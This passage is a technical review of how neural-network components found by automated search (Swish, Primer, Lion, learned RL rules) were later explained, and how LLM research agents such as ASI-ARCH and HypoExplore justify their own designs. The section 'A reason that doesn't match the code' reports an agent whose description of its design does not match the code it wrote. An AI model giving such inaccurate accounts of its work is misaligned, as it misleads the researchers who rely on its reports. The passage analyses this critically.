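The learning rate is a good test case because researchers have approached it both by fitting data and by deriving a rule from theory. Greff and colleagues drew an early rule from data. They found little interaction between the learning rate and the size of an LSTM, and advised tuning the rate on a small network before training a large one.

The evidence covered layers of 20 to 200 memory blocks, and good learning rates spanned up to a factor of 100. If the best rate fell in inverse proportion to layer size, it would change only tenfold between the smallest and largest networks, so a rate chosen for one could still work for the other. The advice was reasonable for those sizes but might fail for a network a thousand times wider.

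*Predictable Scale* fitted its rule, known as the Step Law, to thousands of language-model training runs. The rule gives the learning rate as η = c·N^(−a)·D^b, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and c, a and b come from the fit. The researchers set the learning rate of each run themselves, so the relation is based on interventions, not just on the values other developers happened to use.

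But the formula doesn't explain why the best rate falls as models grow, so researchers can't use it to predict what would happen with a different training method or a different scale of starting weights. They also have to check case by case whether its constants transfer, as the dataset-dependent fit in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* suggests.

The maximal update parametrization (μP) instead starts from how one training step changes a layer's output. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Adam, a common training method for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The gradient for wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ, so the changes tend to reinforce each other, and y changes by about η·Σ|xᵢ|. This sum grows in proportion to n, so doubling the layer's width requires halving the learning rate to keep the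 effect of a step constant.

For example, if the best learning rate for a hidden layer is 0.004 at a width of 256, it should be 0.001 at a width of 1,024. The starting weights need a different correction because their signs are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with √n. Dividing the starting weights by √n keeps the initial output steady but doesn't correct the size of the later steps. The complete scheme also has separate rules for the input and output layers.

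This derivation supplies a mechanism and a prediction that the best learning rate should fall as a network widens, unless the correction is applied, in which case it should stay the same. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the prediction in 2022 by tuning a transformer with 40 million weights and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size.

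The derived rule does better on the mechanism test and gives a reason to expect transfer to untried widths. The Step Law accounts for the amount of training data, which the derivation above leaves out, and may be more accurate for models like those in its sample.

Researchers can also check the two against each other. If they make a transformer wider but not deeper, N grows roughly with the square of the width n, so a learning rate proportional to 1/n corresponds to an exponent a of 1/2. A clearly different exponent in such an experiment would mean that the single-step argument misses something that affects the best learning rate over a whole training run.

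## Components found by search and explained afterwards

The width rule for learning rates began with a theory of what one training step does. A search instead returns something that works, and people then have to find out why. They have had the best chance of explaining small components, such as a single formula or a few lines of code, because they can change these while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

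### Swish

An activation function is the function that a unit applies to its weighted sum. In 2017 the usual choice was ReLU, which returns max(x, 0). In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a replacement among formulas that combined basic functions, such as x², sin x and max(x, 0), using operations such as addition and multiplication. The largest search spaces held about 10^12 formulas. Their program put each candidate into a small residual network, trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and recorded its accuracy.

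The best formula, which they named Swish, is

f(x) = x·σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant or a trained number. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76, an input of −1 gives −0.27 and an input of −5 gives −0.03, so the curve dips below zero and comes back up. For very large β, Swish is almost the same as ReLU.

Ramachandran and colleagues found that simple functions beat complicated ones and that most of the best functions used x itself in their last operation, as ReLU does. Some added a sine or cosine to x. Functions that used division usually failed, because the output explodes when the denominator comes close to zero. Only this last finding comes with a clear mechanism. When the team retrained eight of the discovered functions in three larger networks, only Swish and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all three. Using x in the last operation did not guarantee success,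 since x·(sinh⁻¹ x)² also does this but reached 52.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 in one network where ReLU reached 74.2.

"Searching for Activation Functions" attributes part of Swish's success to its dip below zero for negative inputs. The evidence is that a large share of the inputs to Swish in a trained network fell between −5 and 0, but this shows only that inputs reach the dip. Softplus, log(1 + e^x), is smooth like Swish but has no dip, and it was more accurate than Swish in two of the three networks tested on CIFAR-100, with 76.0 against 75.1 per cent and 78.4 against 78.0. Swish did better than Softplus on six of nine models overall, so the dip may help, but the two functions also differ in other ways.

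Swish was more useful as evidence against an older explanation of why ReLU works well. One supposed advantage of ReLU is that its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so gradients pass through without shrinking. The slope of Swish with β = 1 is below 1 for every input under about 1.25, yet networks with Swish trained well. Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that this property of ReLU may no longer be an advantage in modern networks.

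The Swish formula was also not entirely new, since with β = 1 it is the sigmoid-weighted linear unit, which Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits the β = 1 version to Elfwing. Elfwing and colleagues derived that version from a network whose units switch on at random. If a unit contributes x when it is on, and is on with probability σ(x), its average contribution is x·σ(x). This derivation explains what the formula represents, but not why it should classify photographs better than ReLU.

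### Squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a better transformer by using an evolutionary algorithm to edit the transformer's code. Every candidate got the same training budget, so a change that slowed each step could still win if the model then needed far fewer steps. The search tried about 25,000 programs. It had to start from copies of the ordinary transformer because 78 per cent of random programs of similar length broke down within five minutes of training.

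The winning program differed from a transformer in many ways at once. So and colleagues tested the changes one at a time.

| Change in the winning program | Result of testing it separately |
|---|---|
| Squaring the output of ReLU | Reliable improvement |
| A small convolution after each projection in attention | Reliable improvement |
| Normalising after the feed-forward layer instead of before | Helped in some cases |
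| Much wider feed-forward layers | Large gain at 35 million weights, less in larger models |
| Sharing weights between two of the attention projections | Usually harmful |
| Multiplying some values by −1.12 | No meaningful difference |

The harmful and useless changes survived because the search scored only whole programs. Anyone who tried to explain the winning program with those changes still in it might have looked for a reason for −1.12.

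So and colleagues could partly explain why squared ReLU, the most effective change, worked. It is a special case of ReGLU, one of the gated units whose success Shazeer had attributed to divine benevolence. ReGLU multiplies Ux by max(Vx, 0), where U and V are two matrices of weights. If U and V are the same matrix, each entry z of Ux becomes z·max(z, 0), which is the square of ReLU. This is 9 for z = 3 and 0 for z = −2. So and colleagues, who included Shazeer, believe that squared ReLU captures the benefit of gating without the extra weights.

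The question then becomes why gating helps, which nobody had explained in 2021. Lyu and colleagues later analyzed gates that have their own matrix, so someone would have to check whether their analysis still holds when the two matrices are equal.

The two useful changes passed a demanding transfer test. At about 500 million weights, the full Primer model used 4.2 times less computation to match an established transformer. A version with only the two changes also trained faster than the ordinary transformer on several datasets. But among models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, Primer did no better than a transformer with known improvements.

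### Tricks that appear on some tasks: AutoML-Zero

The evolutionary search in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with much less. The programs began empty, and the search could add operations from a set of 65, all of roughly high-school level, with no derivatives or ready-made network layers. Each program had one function to set up its variables, one to make predictions and one to learn from errors. On artificial tasks, the search assembled a two-layer network and the gradient method for training it.

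On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best evolved program reached 84.06 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.22 for a hand-designed two-layer network. Real and colleagues cleaned up its code and recognised several known techniques. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps. Removing these features one by one confirmed that they were useful.

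The researchers then asked why certain tricks appear on certain tasks. They changed one condition of the task, ran the search 30 times, and compared the results with 30 control runs.

| Condition | Trick that appeared | Runs with the trick | Control runs with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 training examples | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Only 10 passes over the data | Learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
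| Ten classes | Learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first control had 800 examples and the second had 100 passes over the data. Because these controls changed the task, they show that scarce data caused the search to favour noise and short training caused it to favour a falling learning rate. Both results fit what people already knew. Noise makes it harder for a network to memorise a few examples, and a falling learning rate lets a short run take large steps first and settle at the end.

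The third trick is just as reproducible, with a probability below 10^−11 of arising by chance, but Real and colleagues wrote that they did not know the reason. No existing idea about learning rates seems to give a reason to use the average weight. The expression may merely happen to give a suitable number. Real and colleagues found such accidents in other programs, which set a hyperparameter to something like v·v because the product had a good value on the search tasks. People had to find these lines and replace them with a constant before the programs would work on new tasks.

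Their way of choosing what to explain is worth copying. They looked for pieces of code that recurred in independent runs, deleted them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether they helped there too. The insertion test helps rule out code that works only in the program where it evolved.

### Lion: from evolved program to update rule

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The standard choice for large models has been AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues (2023) started from AdamW and used an evolutionary search to rewrite it with 45 mathematical functions. The search used as much computation as one Google TPU chip does in about 3,000 days. In a random search,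 the best of two million programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

They called the result Lion. For each weight w, Lion stores one number m, a running average of past gradients. Given the current gradient g, a training step does the following:

1. Compute c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Replace w with w − η(sign(c) + λw).
3. Replace m with β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount, η. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one number for each weight instead of two.

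People produced these three lines by simplifying a program the search had found. Before that, software automatically removed the statements that had no effect, which made up about 70 per cent of a typical evolved program.

| In the evolved program | What people did |
|---|---|
| Limits on the gradient, followed by its arcsine | Removed both after seeing no loss of quality |
| m divided by the square root of m² | Wrote it as sign(m) |
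| A hyperbolic cosine stored in m | Removed it, because the next step overwrites m |
| Two averages, with factors 0.899 and 1.109 | Combined them into one stored average |

The last simplification is algebraic. The evolved program computes m = 0.101g + 0.899v from a stored value v, then replaces v with −0.109g + 1.109m. Substituting the first expression into the second gives 0.003g + 0.997v, an ordinary running average. Xiangning Chen and colleagues rounded the factors 0.899 and 1.109 to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. This shortens the average's memory from about 330 steps to about 100, so Lion's default β₂ is partly a human choice.

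"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" offers intuitions about why Lion performs well. It suggests that taking the sign adds noise by discarding the size of the gradient, and that noise can help a network generalise. Consistent with this, a vision transformer trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was 2 percentage points more accurate on new images. However, the paper did not vary the noise separately. Its ablation of the two averages is stronger evidence. Using a single average for both purposes lowered a small vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 79.46 per cent to about 78.2, below AdamW's 78.89.

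### The proof about Lion

Within a year, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical account of Lion in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. They proved that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The bound follows from the second line of the update. Since the sign has size 1, the new weight satisfies

|new w| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|w| + η

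provided ηλ is less than 1. If |w| is at most 1/λ, the right side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ, so a weight inside the bound stays inside. If |w| is larger, subtracting 1/λ from both sides shows that the excess shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηλ at every step.

Take λ = 10 and η = 0.01, which puts the bound at 0.1, and suppose that the gradients always push the weight upwards.

| Weight before the step | Push from the sign | Pull from weight decay | Weight after the step |
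|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.01 | −0.005 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

The push is always 0.01, while the pull grows with the weight, and the two balance when the weight is 0.1. A weight that starts at 0.3 exceeds this bound by 0.2. The excess falls to 0.18 after one step and to about 0.024 after 20 steps.

The table also suggests why Lion finds a minimum within the bound. A weight below 0.1 keeps moving as long as the gradients push it the same way. It can settle only where the gradient is near zero and the pushes change direction, or at the bound with the gradient still pushing it outwards. These are the conditions for a minimum of the loss when weights cannot pass the bound.

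Turning this into a proof is harder, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while, so the loss doesn't fall at every step. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found another quantity that does keep falling when the steps are very small, known as a Lyapunov function. In the notation used above it is

H = loss + k·Σ(|m| + λwm)

where the sum runs over all weights and k is a positive constant. Inside the bound, λ|w| is at most 1, so each term of the sum is zero or more, and it is zero when m = 0. Driving H down therefore drives down the loss. For steps of ordinary size, a similar result holds up to an error that shrinks with the learning rate. As usual for neural networks, the minimum may be only a local one.

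Changing the weight decay coefficient λ tested the theory's predictions. With λ = 10, nearly all the weights of an image network moved inside ±0.1 within about 200 steps. With λ = 20 they moved inside ±0.05, and with λ = 0 they kept growing. The theory also explains the effect of weight decay in a way that someone tuning Lion can use without running any calculation. A moderate λ speeds up training by quickly bringing the weights into range, while a large one excludes the best solution and raises the final loss.

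The proof does not explain why Lion often beats AdamW. Lizhang Chen and colleagues replaced Lion's sign function with others, each of which limits the weights differently. The sign function worked best for a vision transformer and for GPT-2, but the trend reversed for a ResNet-50. So the advantage of its limit depends on the network, and the proof does not show why. The proof also does not address the noise that Lion's inventors thought important.

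Lizhang Chen and colleagues found it surprising that a random search had produced an algorithm with such a rich theory, and asked whether this was a coincidence. The derivation of the bound suggests that part of it was not, because the derivation needs only updates of limited size and weight decay proportional to the weight, and the weight decay was already in AdamW, where the search started. The decrease in H also depends on how the momentum works, so it is harder to attribute to the starting point.

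The theory prompted by this search also applies to Muon, an optimiser that people designed by hand. Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu (2025) used it in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* to show that Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input.

Another search adds weaker support for sign-based updates. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolved optimiser that also uses signs but keeps some of Adam's scaling. It discounts old gradients faster than Adam does, which may just suit the search's 500-step training runs. As with the wide cells that learn quickly, searches can agree because of how they score candidates.

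### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action. As in Zoph and Le's search, actions that earn more than the average reward become more likely. Large changes can ruin a policy, so most algorithms limit them. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the best-known hand-designed method, stops encouraging a change once the ratio r of new to old probability has moved more than about 20 per cent from 1.

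*Mirror Learning* (2022) provides a theory that covers PPO and many related methods. In this theory, a penalty called a drift function restrains policy changes. According to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a valid drift function must never be negative, must be zero when the policy doesn't change, and must have zero slope at that point. Any such function gives an algorithm that, in theory, improves at every update and converges to the best possible return.

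In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a drift function within this theory. They represented the function by a small neural network and trained it to produce agents that earn high rewards. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) describes how they arranged the network's inputs so that it met the theory's conditions whatever its weights were. The theoretical guarantee was therefore in place before the search began, whereas Lion's was established afterwards.

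A neural network is not an explanation, so Lu and colleagues studied the shape of the learned function and wrote a formula with the same main features. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better an action was than average. For a good action, with A above zero, their drift is

max(0, u − 2·tanh(u/2)), where u = (r − 1)A

For a bad action, u is A·log r, and 0.6 replaces both 2s. The formula satisfies the three conditions because u − 2·tanh(u/2) and its slope are zero at u = 0.

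People can now work out how the rule behaves. If A = 1 and the policy has already made the action 1.5 times as likely, PPO stops pushing the probability up, while the new rule still pushes with 94 per cent of the original strength. If A = −1 and the action has become half as likely, PPO again stops, but the new rule pushes the probability back up with about a third of the original strength. The learned rule thus allows larger increases for good actions than PPO does, and smaller decreases for bad ones. A plausible benefit is that the agent keeps trying actions that may only have had bad luck, though the formula doesn't prove this.

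Lu and colleagues tested the formula as a standalone algorithm on simulated robots, and it performed well, even in settings that were not part of the search. This is a good check that the formula captured what mattered in the network.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved better performance but explained less of what they found. Their learned rule, DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, beat hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. It is a large neural network that determines how the agent updates its policy and also trains the agent to make predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. The researchers studied how these predictions behaved and found that they became more confident shortly before the agent received a large reward or strongly preferred one action. The predictions also contained information about such events that the agent's other outputs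 lacked, and agents performed worse without them. These findings show roughly what the predictions are about, but nobody has reduced the rule to a formula that a person could reason with.

### Activation functions from AlphaEvolve

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system, to search for activation functions. The search could use any Python function below a limit on computation, whereas Ramachandran and colleagues, who found Swish, had chosen from a list.

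In the small, artificial test, a network with three layers of 64 units learned polynomials, products of sines, or equations from physics on one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and the program scored it on another, such as 0.5 to 1. Vitvitskyi and colleagues hoped that functions that helped a network extrapolate here would help elsewhere. They then tried the best ones on four ordinary benchmarks, including CLRS-30, where networks learn algorithms such as sorting on short inputs and are tested on longer ones. In the table, a lower synthetic error is better, and the other columns are scores out of 100.

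| Function | Synthetic error (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 | CLRS-30 | Molecules | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 61.0 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7 | 86.2 | 75.6 | 73.5 |

GELU is an older hand-designed function that looks much like Swish, and the search often rediscovered it. GELUSine adds 0.1·sin x to GELU. GELU-Sinc multiplies GELU by 1 + sin(πx)/(2πx), which adds a ripple that shrinks as x moves away from zero. GELU-Sinc did best on CLRS-30, but plain GELU achieved about half of the same gain over ReLU and was slightly better than GELU-Sinc on ImageNet.

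The Turbulent function had the lowest error on synthetic data in the table but the worst results on images. It uses the mean and spread of the whole batch. Later in the search, such functions became very elaborate and overfitted the synthetic data, so the researchers had to pick functions from the middle of the search, before the score stopped being a good guide.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the sine terms let a network store a pattern and recover it outside the training range, because a sine repeats. They support this by showing that the inputs to these functions ranged from about −2 to 2, wide enough for the added ripple to affect the output. But a sine takes about 6.3 units to repeat, so GELUSine doesn't complete a cycle in that range. GELU-Sinc fades instead of repeating, and it came from the search on polynomials, which aren't periodic. The conjecture may be right for some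 tasks, but it doesn't fit the most successful function well. Replacing the sine with a non-repeating curve that has the same shape between −2 and 2 would test the conjecture.

The language model also wrote reasons into the code, as the agents of ASI-ARCH do, because the prompt required a theoretical justification for every proposal. One elaborate function came with six numbered reasons why it should generalise, but it was among the functions that did badly on images. Vitvitskyi and colleagues question whether these reasons are valid and recommend treating them as hypotheses to test. They leave a theoretical analysis of the functions to future work.

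### Readable output and existing theory

In the cases that people explained best, someone could read the result. Lion is three lines long, while DiscoRL is encoded across the weights of a network. Xiangning Chen and colleagues chose to search over programs partly because programs are easier to analyse. People still did much of the work of making the output readable. The Lion search also found other optimisers, and Chen and colleagues picked Lion in part for its simplicity. Lu and colleagues started from a network and had to find the formula themselves.

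Second, researchers could draw on existing theory. Lizhang Chen and colleagues had the mathematics of constrained optimisation, Lu and colleagues had Mirror Learning, and So and colleagues could compare squared ReLU with gated units. Where no theory was available, as with the learning rate that AutoML-Zero computed from the average weight, a reproducible result remained unexplained. The two conditions together are not enough. Swish is a one-line formula with an earlier derivation, but there is still no tested explanation of why it beats ReLU.

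In all these cases, people supplied the explanation. The searches acted as a muse in Krenn and colleagues' sense, by finding components that no one had thought worth explaining.

### Are only the explained successes remembered?

Lion and Swish are well known because they worked, and theorists prefer to study widely used components, so a list of explained discoveries could make explanation look far more common than it is. The same papers contain plenty of evidence for this concern. PowerSign and AddSign, two optimisers from a 2017 search, reached about 77.4 per cent in the vision-transformer comparison where AdamW reached 78.89 and Lion 79.46. Six of the eight activation functions that Ramachandran and colleagues retested did worse than ReLU in at least one test. In Primer, only squared ReLU has even a partial explanation, and one of AutoML-Zero's three adaptations has no explanation.

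The objection doesn't weaken the individual explanations. The bound on Lion's weights is a theorem, so it would hold even if every other optimiser found by search had failed. One such case is enough to show that people can come to understand a component after a search has found it, but a collection of famous cases isn't enough to determine how often this happens.

A fair estimate of how often components found by search can be explained would require taking everything a set of searches returned, including components nobody adopted, and counting the ones people could explain after a fixed amount of effort. It would need the same count for hand-designed components, because researchers also mostly study the ones that get adopted. Researchers studied batch normalization carefully because nearly everyone used it, and few go back to explain a hand-designed layer that failed.

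## Search agents that write their own explanations

Searches found Lion and squared ReLU, and people later worked out why they behave as they do. Since 2025, language-model agents have been writing their own explanations. An agent proposes a design, gives a reason why it should work, trains it and comments on the result, sometimes more than a thousand times in one search. These reasons are claims about designs, so the four tests apply to them. The result can contradict a reason the agent wrote before training, but a reason written afterwards only has to fit a score the agent has already seen.

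### ASI-ARCH

Xu and colleagues released ASI-ARCH in July 2025 and revised their paper in 2026. The system searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear attention model.

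In each round, a language model called the Researcher reads summaries of earlier designs, along with entries from a library that Xu and colleagues compiled from about 100 papers. It then writes the code for a new design and a motivation for it. After training, another language model, the Analyzer, writes an account of the result for later rounds. The design's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: one for improvement in training loss, one for accuracy on standard tests, and one from a language model that judges qualities such as novelty and elegance.

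The search moved from small models to larger ones. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Weights in each model | Training text | Designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet |

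The gain of 0.97 points is in average accuracy over 14 tests. Mamba2, the strongest hand-designed competitor, gained 0.34 points, and the other four finalists gained between 0.07 and 0.75. The best model gained 1.52 points on the eight tests the search had used to choose designs and 0.25 on the six new ones.

Differences of about a point are hard to trust. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet when both had 340 million weights, but 0.88 points lower on the same seven tests when both had 1.3 billion. The finalists also needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 for DeltaNet. DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text in the time it took to train one of them. A comparison at equal training time would show how much of the gain remains.

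### Comparing similar designs

Xu and colleagues write that ASI-ARCH improves partly "by understanding why certain designs succeed". They base this on the Analyzer's comparison of each design with its parent and siblings. If two designs differ in only a few components, the difference in their scores should show what those components contribute. They say this approximates an ablation without extra controlled runs.

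But an ablation needs the extra runs to be informative. If two siblings differ in a gate, a convolution and the starting values of some weights, a single difference in score doesn't show how much each change contributed. The scores are also noisy. At the smallest size, each test had 500 questions, so the average over seven tests covers 3,500. At an accuracy of 37 per cent, the sampling error is √(0.37 × 0.63/3,500), or about 0.8 points. About half of the 105 winners had beaten Gated DeltaNet by less than that at this size, or not at all. Some of the error cancels when designs are compared, because they all answer the same questions, but variation between random seeds in training would add more.

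The Analyzer's conclusions from small models may not hold for larger ones either. Of the 105 winners, the most accurate at 20 million weights (40.69 per cent) fell below the median at 340 million, and the most accurate at 340 million had scored only 37.03 per cent at the smaller size. A language model could write a convincing explanation of either small-scale result.

If the Analyzer's accounts contained lessons that build up over time, good designs should have become more common as the search went on. Instead, the number of state-of-the-art designs grew at a nearly constant rate. Xu and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that more computation reliably brings more discoveries, but it doesn't show that later experiments benefited from earlier ones. The system does reject designs similar to earlier ones, though, so accumulated knowledge may be compensating for easy discoveries running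 out.

Xu and colleagues don't report running the search without the Analyzer's accounts, which would directly test whether the accounts help. They compare ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general code-evolution system, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH's best designs had lower loss and higher accuracy. But about 45 of its attempts (37.4 per cent) produced a usable design, against 10 (8.3 per cent) for OpenEvolve, and the best of 45 tends to beat the best of 10 even when the designs are equally good on average. ASI-ARCH also had its library and several checks on the code, so the comparison can't show what the Analyzer added.

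### Where the winning ideas came from

Another language model sorted the ideas in each design by origin.

| Origin of the idea | In the 105 winners (per cent) | In the other designs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers in the library | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 44.8 | 37.7 |
| Original | 6.6 | 10.4 |

Xu and colleagues take the larger share from earlier experiments as a sign that the best designs depend on such analysis. But this is a correlation, and the labels come from a language model's interpretation of what other language models wrote. The models' training data probably included many of the same papers, which makes it hard to distinguish "original" ideas from remembered ones.

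A library that GPT-5.5 compiled worked about as well as the one made by people. The search reached a best score of 2.55 with the GPT-5.5 library and 2.52 with the human one, a smaller gap than the 0.085 between two identical runs with the human library. So software can collect the relevant papers, though people still did the research in them.

The winners mostly used gates and convolutions, which were already common in hand-designed models, and rarely included exotic ideas such as mechanisms inspired by physics. The scoring may have favoured gates. Xu and colleagues gave the language-model judge a ten-point scale on which DeltaNet scored 5 and Gated DeltaNet, which differs mainly by adding a gate, scored 10. The judge's marks also counted for more as the search went on, because the other two parts of the score levelled off. So the winners may share gates for the same kind of reason that earlier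 searches shared wide, shallow cells. Removing the gates from the five finalists and retraining them would show whether the gates matter, but the paper includes no ablation of the winning designs.

### Rules for other families

The system also turned the patterns in its 105 winning designs into written design rules, mostly about gating, routing between parallel paths and keeping training stable. It then used the rules to modify models with 340 million weights from three other families.

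| Family | Gain (points) | Original accuracy (per cent) | Modified (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 2.05 | 45.55 | 47.60 |
| Mamba2 | 0.35 | 47.84 | 48.19 |
| HGRN2 | 0.14 | 47.67 | 47.81 |

This is a real attempt at a transfer test, and all three models improved. Only GLA, the weakest, improved by much, and it still finished slightly behind the unmodified Mamba2. Xu and colleagues suggest that GLA benefited most because its structure is closest to DeltaNet's, and that the other two had less room for improvement; either explanation may be true.

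The study lacks a control in which the same language model writes variants without the rules. The table reports one selected variant for each family, so some of the gain could come from making several attempts and keeping a good one. The model also knew about gating before the search began. Gideoni and colleagues found that independent samples from a language model were a strong baseline in code evolution, and they could easily be one here.

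### Hypotheses with a condition for failure

An explanation is easier to test if it comes with a prediction. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, a system in which each hypothesis must state a design choice, the networks it applies to, the expected effect, the mechanism and a result that would disprove it. Agents running on GPT-5-mini used these hypotheses to design small networks for CIFAR-10 over 50 rounds.

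A hypothesis normally starts with a confidence c of 0.5. Supporting evidence of strength w, between 0 and 1, raises it to c + 0.2w(1 − c), and contradicting evidence lowers it to c − 0.2wc. Three supporting results of strength 1 would raise it to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.744. Language-model agents decide whether a result supports a hypothesis and how strongly, so the confidence partly measures their opinion.

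Koo and colleagues checked these confidences against later experiments. They counted a prediction as correct if the new design's accuracy differed from its parent's in the predicted direction.

| Confidence before the experiment | Predictions | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 24 | 58 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 109 | 65 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 80 |

They compare these figures with 50 per cent for guessing, but that baseline is too low because new designs usually beat their parents. In a related count of 264 uses of a hypothesis, accuracy improved about 62 per cent of the time, so always predicting an improvement would be right about as often. Only the most confident group did clearly better. If each prediction had a 62 per cent chance of being right, at least 24 of 30 would be correct about 3 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence that the hypotheses contain some knowledge, and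 stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the predictions could have been wrong.

The stated conditions for failure seem to have had less effect. Of 117 hypotheses, the system confirmed 19, refuted three and left 95 undecided. One hypothesis was that a few "global shape tokens" help a network by collecting information about shapes from the whole image and sending it back to every position. It would fail if the tokens didn't reduce mistakes caused by texture when the number of weights and the computation were held fixed. The search doesn't run that test, because it only compares a design with its parent, which may differ in size. Koo and colleagues list this hypothesis among their confirmed findings, but its confidence was 0.601, below their own threshold, with three results for it and two against.

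### A reason that doesn't match the code

The shape-token hypothesis led to HypoExplore's best network, which has 0.9 million weights and reached 94.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. The agent describes it as a network that treats parts of the image as interacting particles, separates their features into frequency bands and gathers them into slots, with the shape tokens as an addition. But the code that Koo and colleagues print is a small residual network with a token module after each of its last two stages, and it has no particles, bands or slots.

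The module doesn't do what the hypothesis describes, either. In the first of those stages, it compares each position in the image with two learned vectors, takes the more similar one, transforms it and adds it to that position's features. No information passes between positions. The last stage has only one vector, so the module adds the same numbers at every position.

The agent reported that the parent design had reached about 57 per cent. The most likely cause of the jump to 94 per cent is that the coding agent wrote an ordinary residual network, which people have used to classify images since 2015. ResNet-18, with 13 times as many weights, scored 95.4 per cent in the same comparison. Deleting the token module and retraining would test this explanation, and each training run in this system takes at most 30 minutes.

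Koo and colleagues found that the search stalled at lower accuracy when they removed the hypotheses. This is evidence that hypotheses help find designs, but even a false one can help if it leads an agent to try something different. The choice of language model also made a large difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the five starting designs reached 92.1 per cent before the system had tested any hypotheses. AgentNAS similarly began with designs that already beat most baselines.

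### Principles in words

A language model derived the rules in ASI-ARCH from successful designs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principle Transfer in Neural Architecture Search via Large Language Models*, had already tried this on a well-understood search space. Their system, LAPT, gave GPT-4 the 50 best cells in NAS-Bench-201 for one image dataset and asked it to find common patterns and state the principles behind them. GPT-4 then converted the principles into limits on the operations allowed at each position, and an evolutionary search within those limits looked for cells for other datasets.

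| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (per cent) | Networks trained | CIFAR-100 accuracy (per cent) | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in the full space | 93.92 | over 500 | 71.84 | over 500 |
| TNAS-BO, which also reuses earlier results | 94.37 | 29 | 73.51 | 59 |
| LAPT | 94.36 | 4.9 | 73.45 | 8.6 |

The principles evidently led to good cells. The counts exclude the training that identifying the first 50 would normally require, but none was needed here because the benchmark table already held every score.

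Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4's principles with those that people had drawn from the same space, and called the first three identical.

| People's principle | GPT-4's principle |
|---|---|
| A skip connection from input to output helps | Put skip connections in the middle layers |
| Average pooling probably hurts | Minimise pooling and the "zero" operation |
| Several 3 × 3 convolutions in one path help | Complex transformations seem to work better than simple ones |

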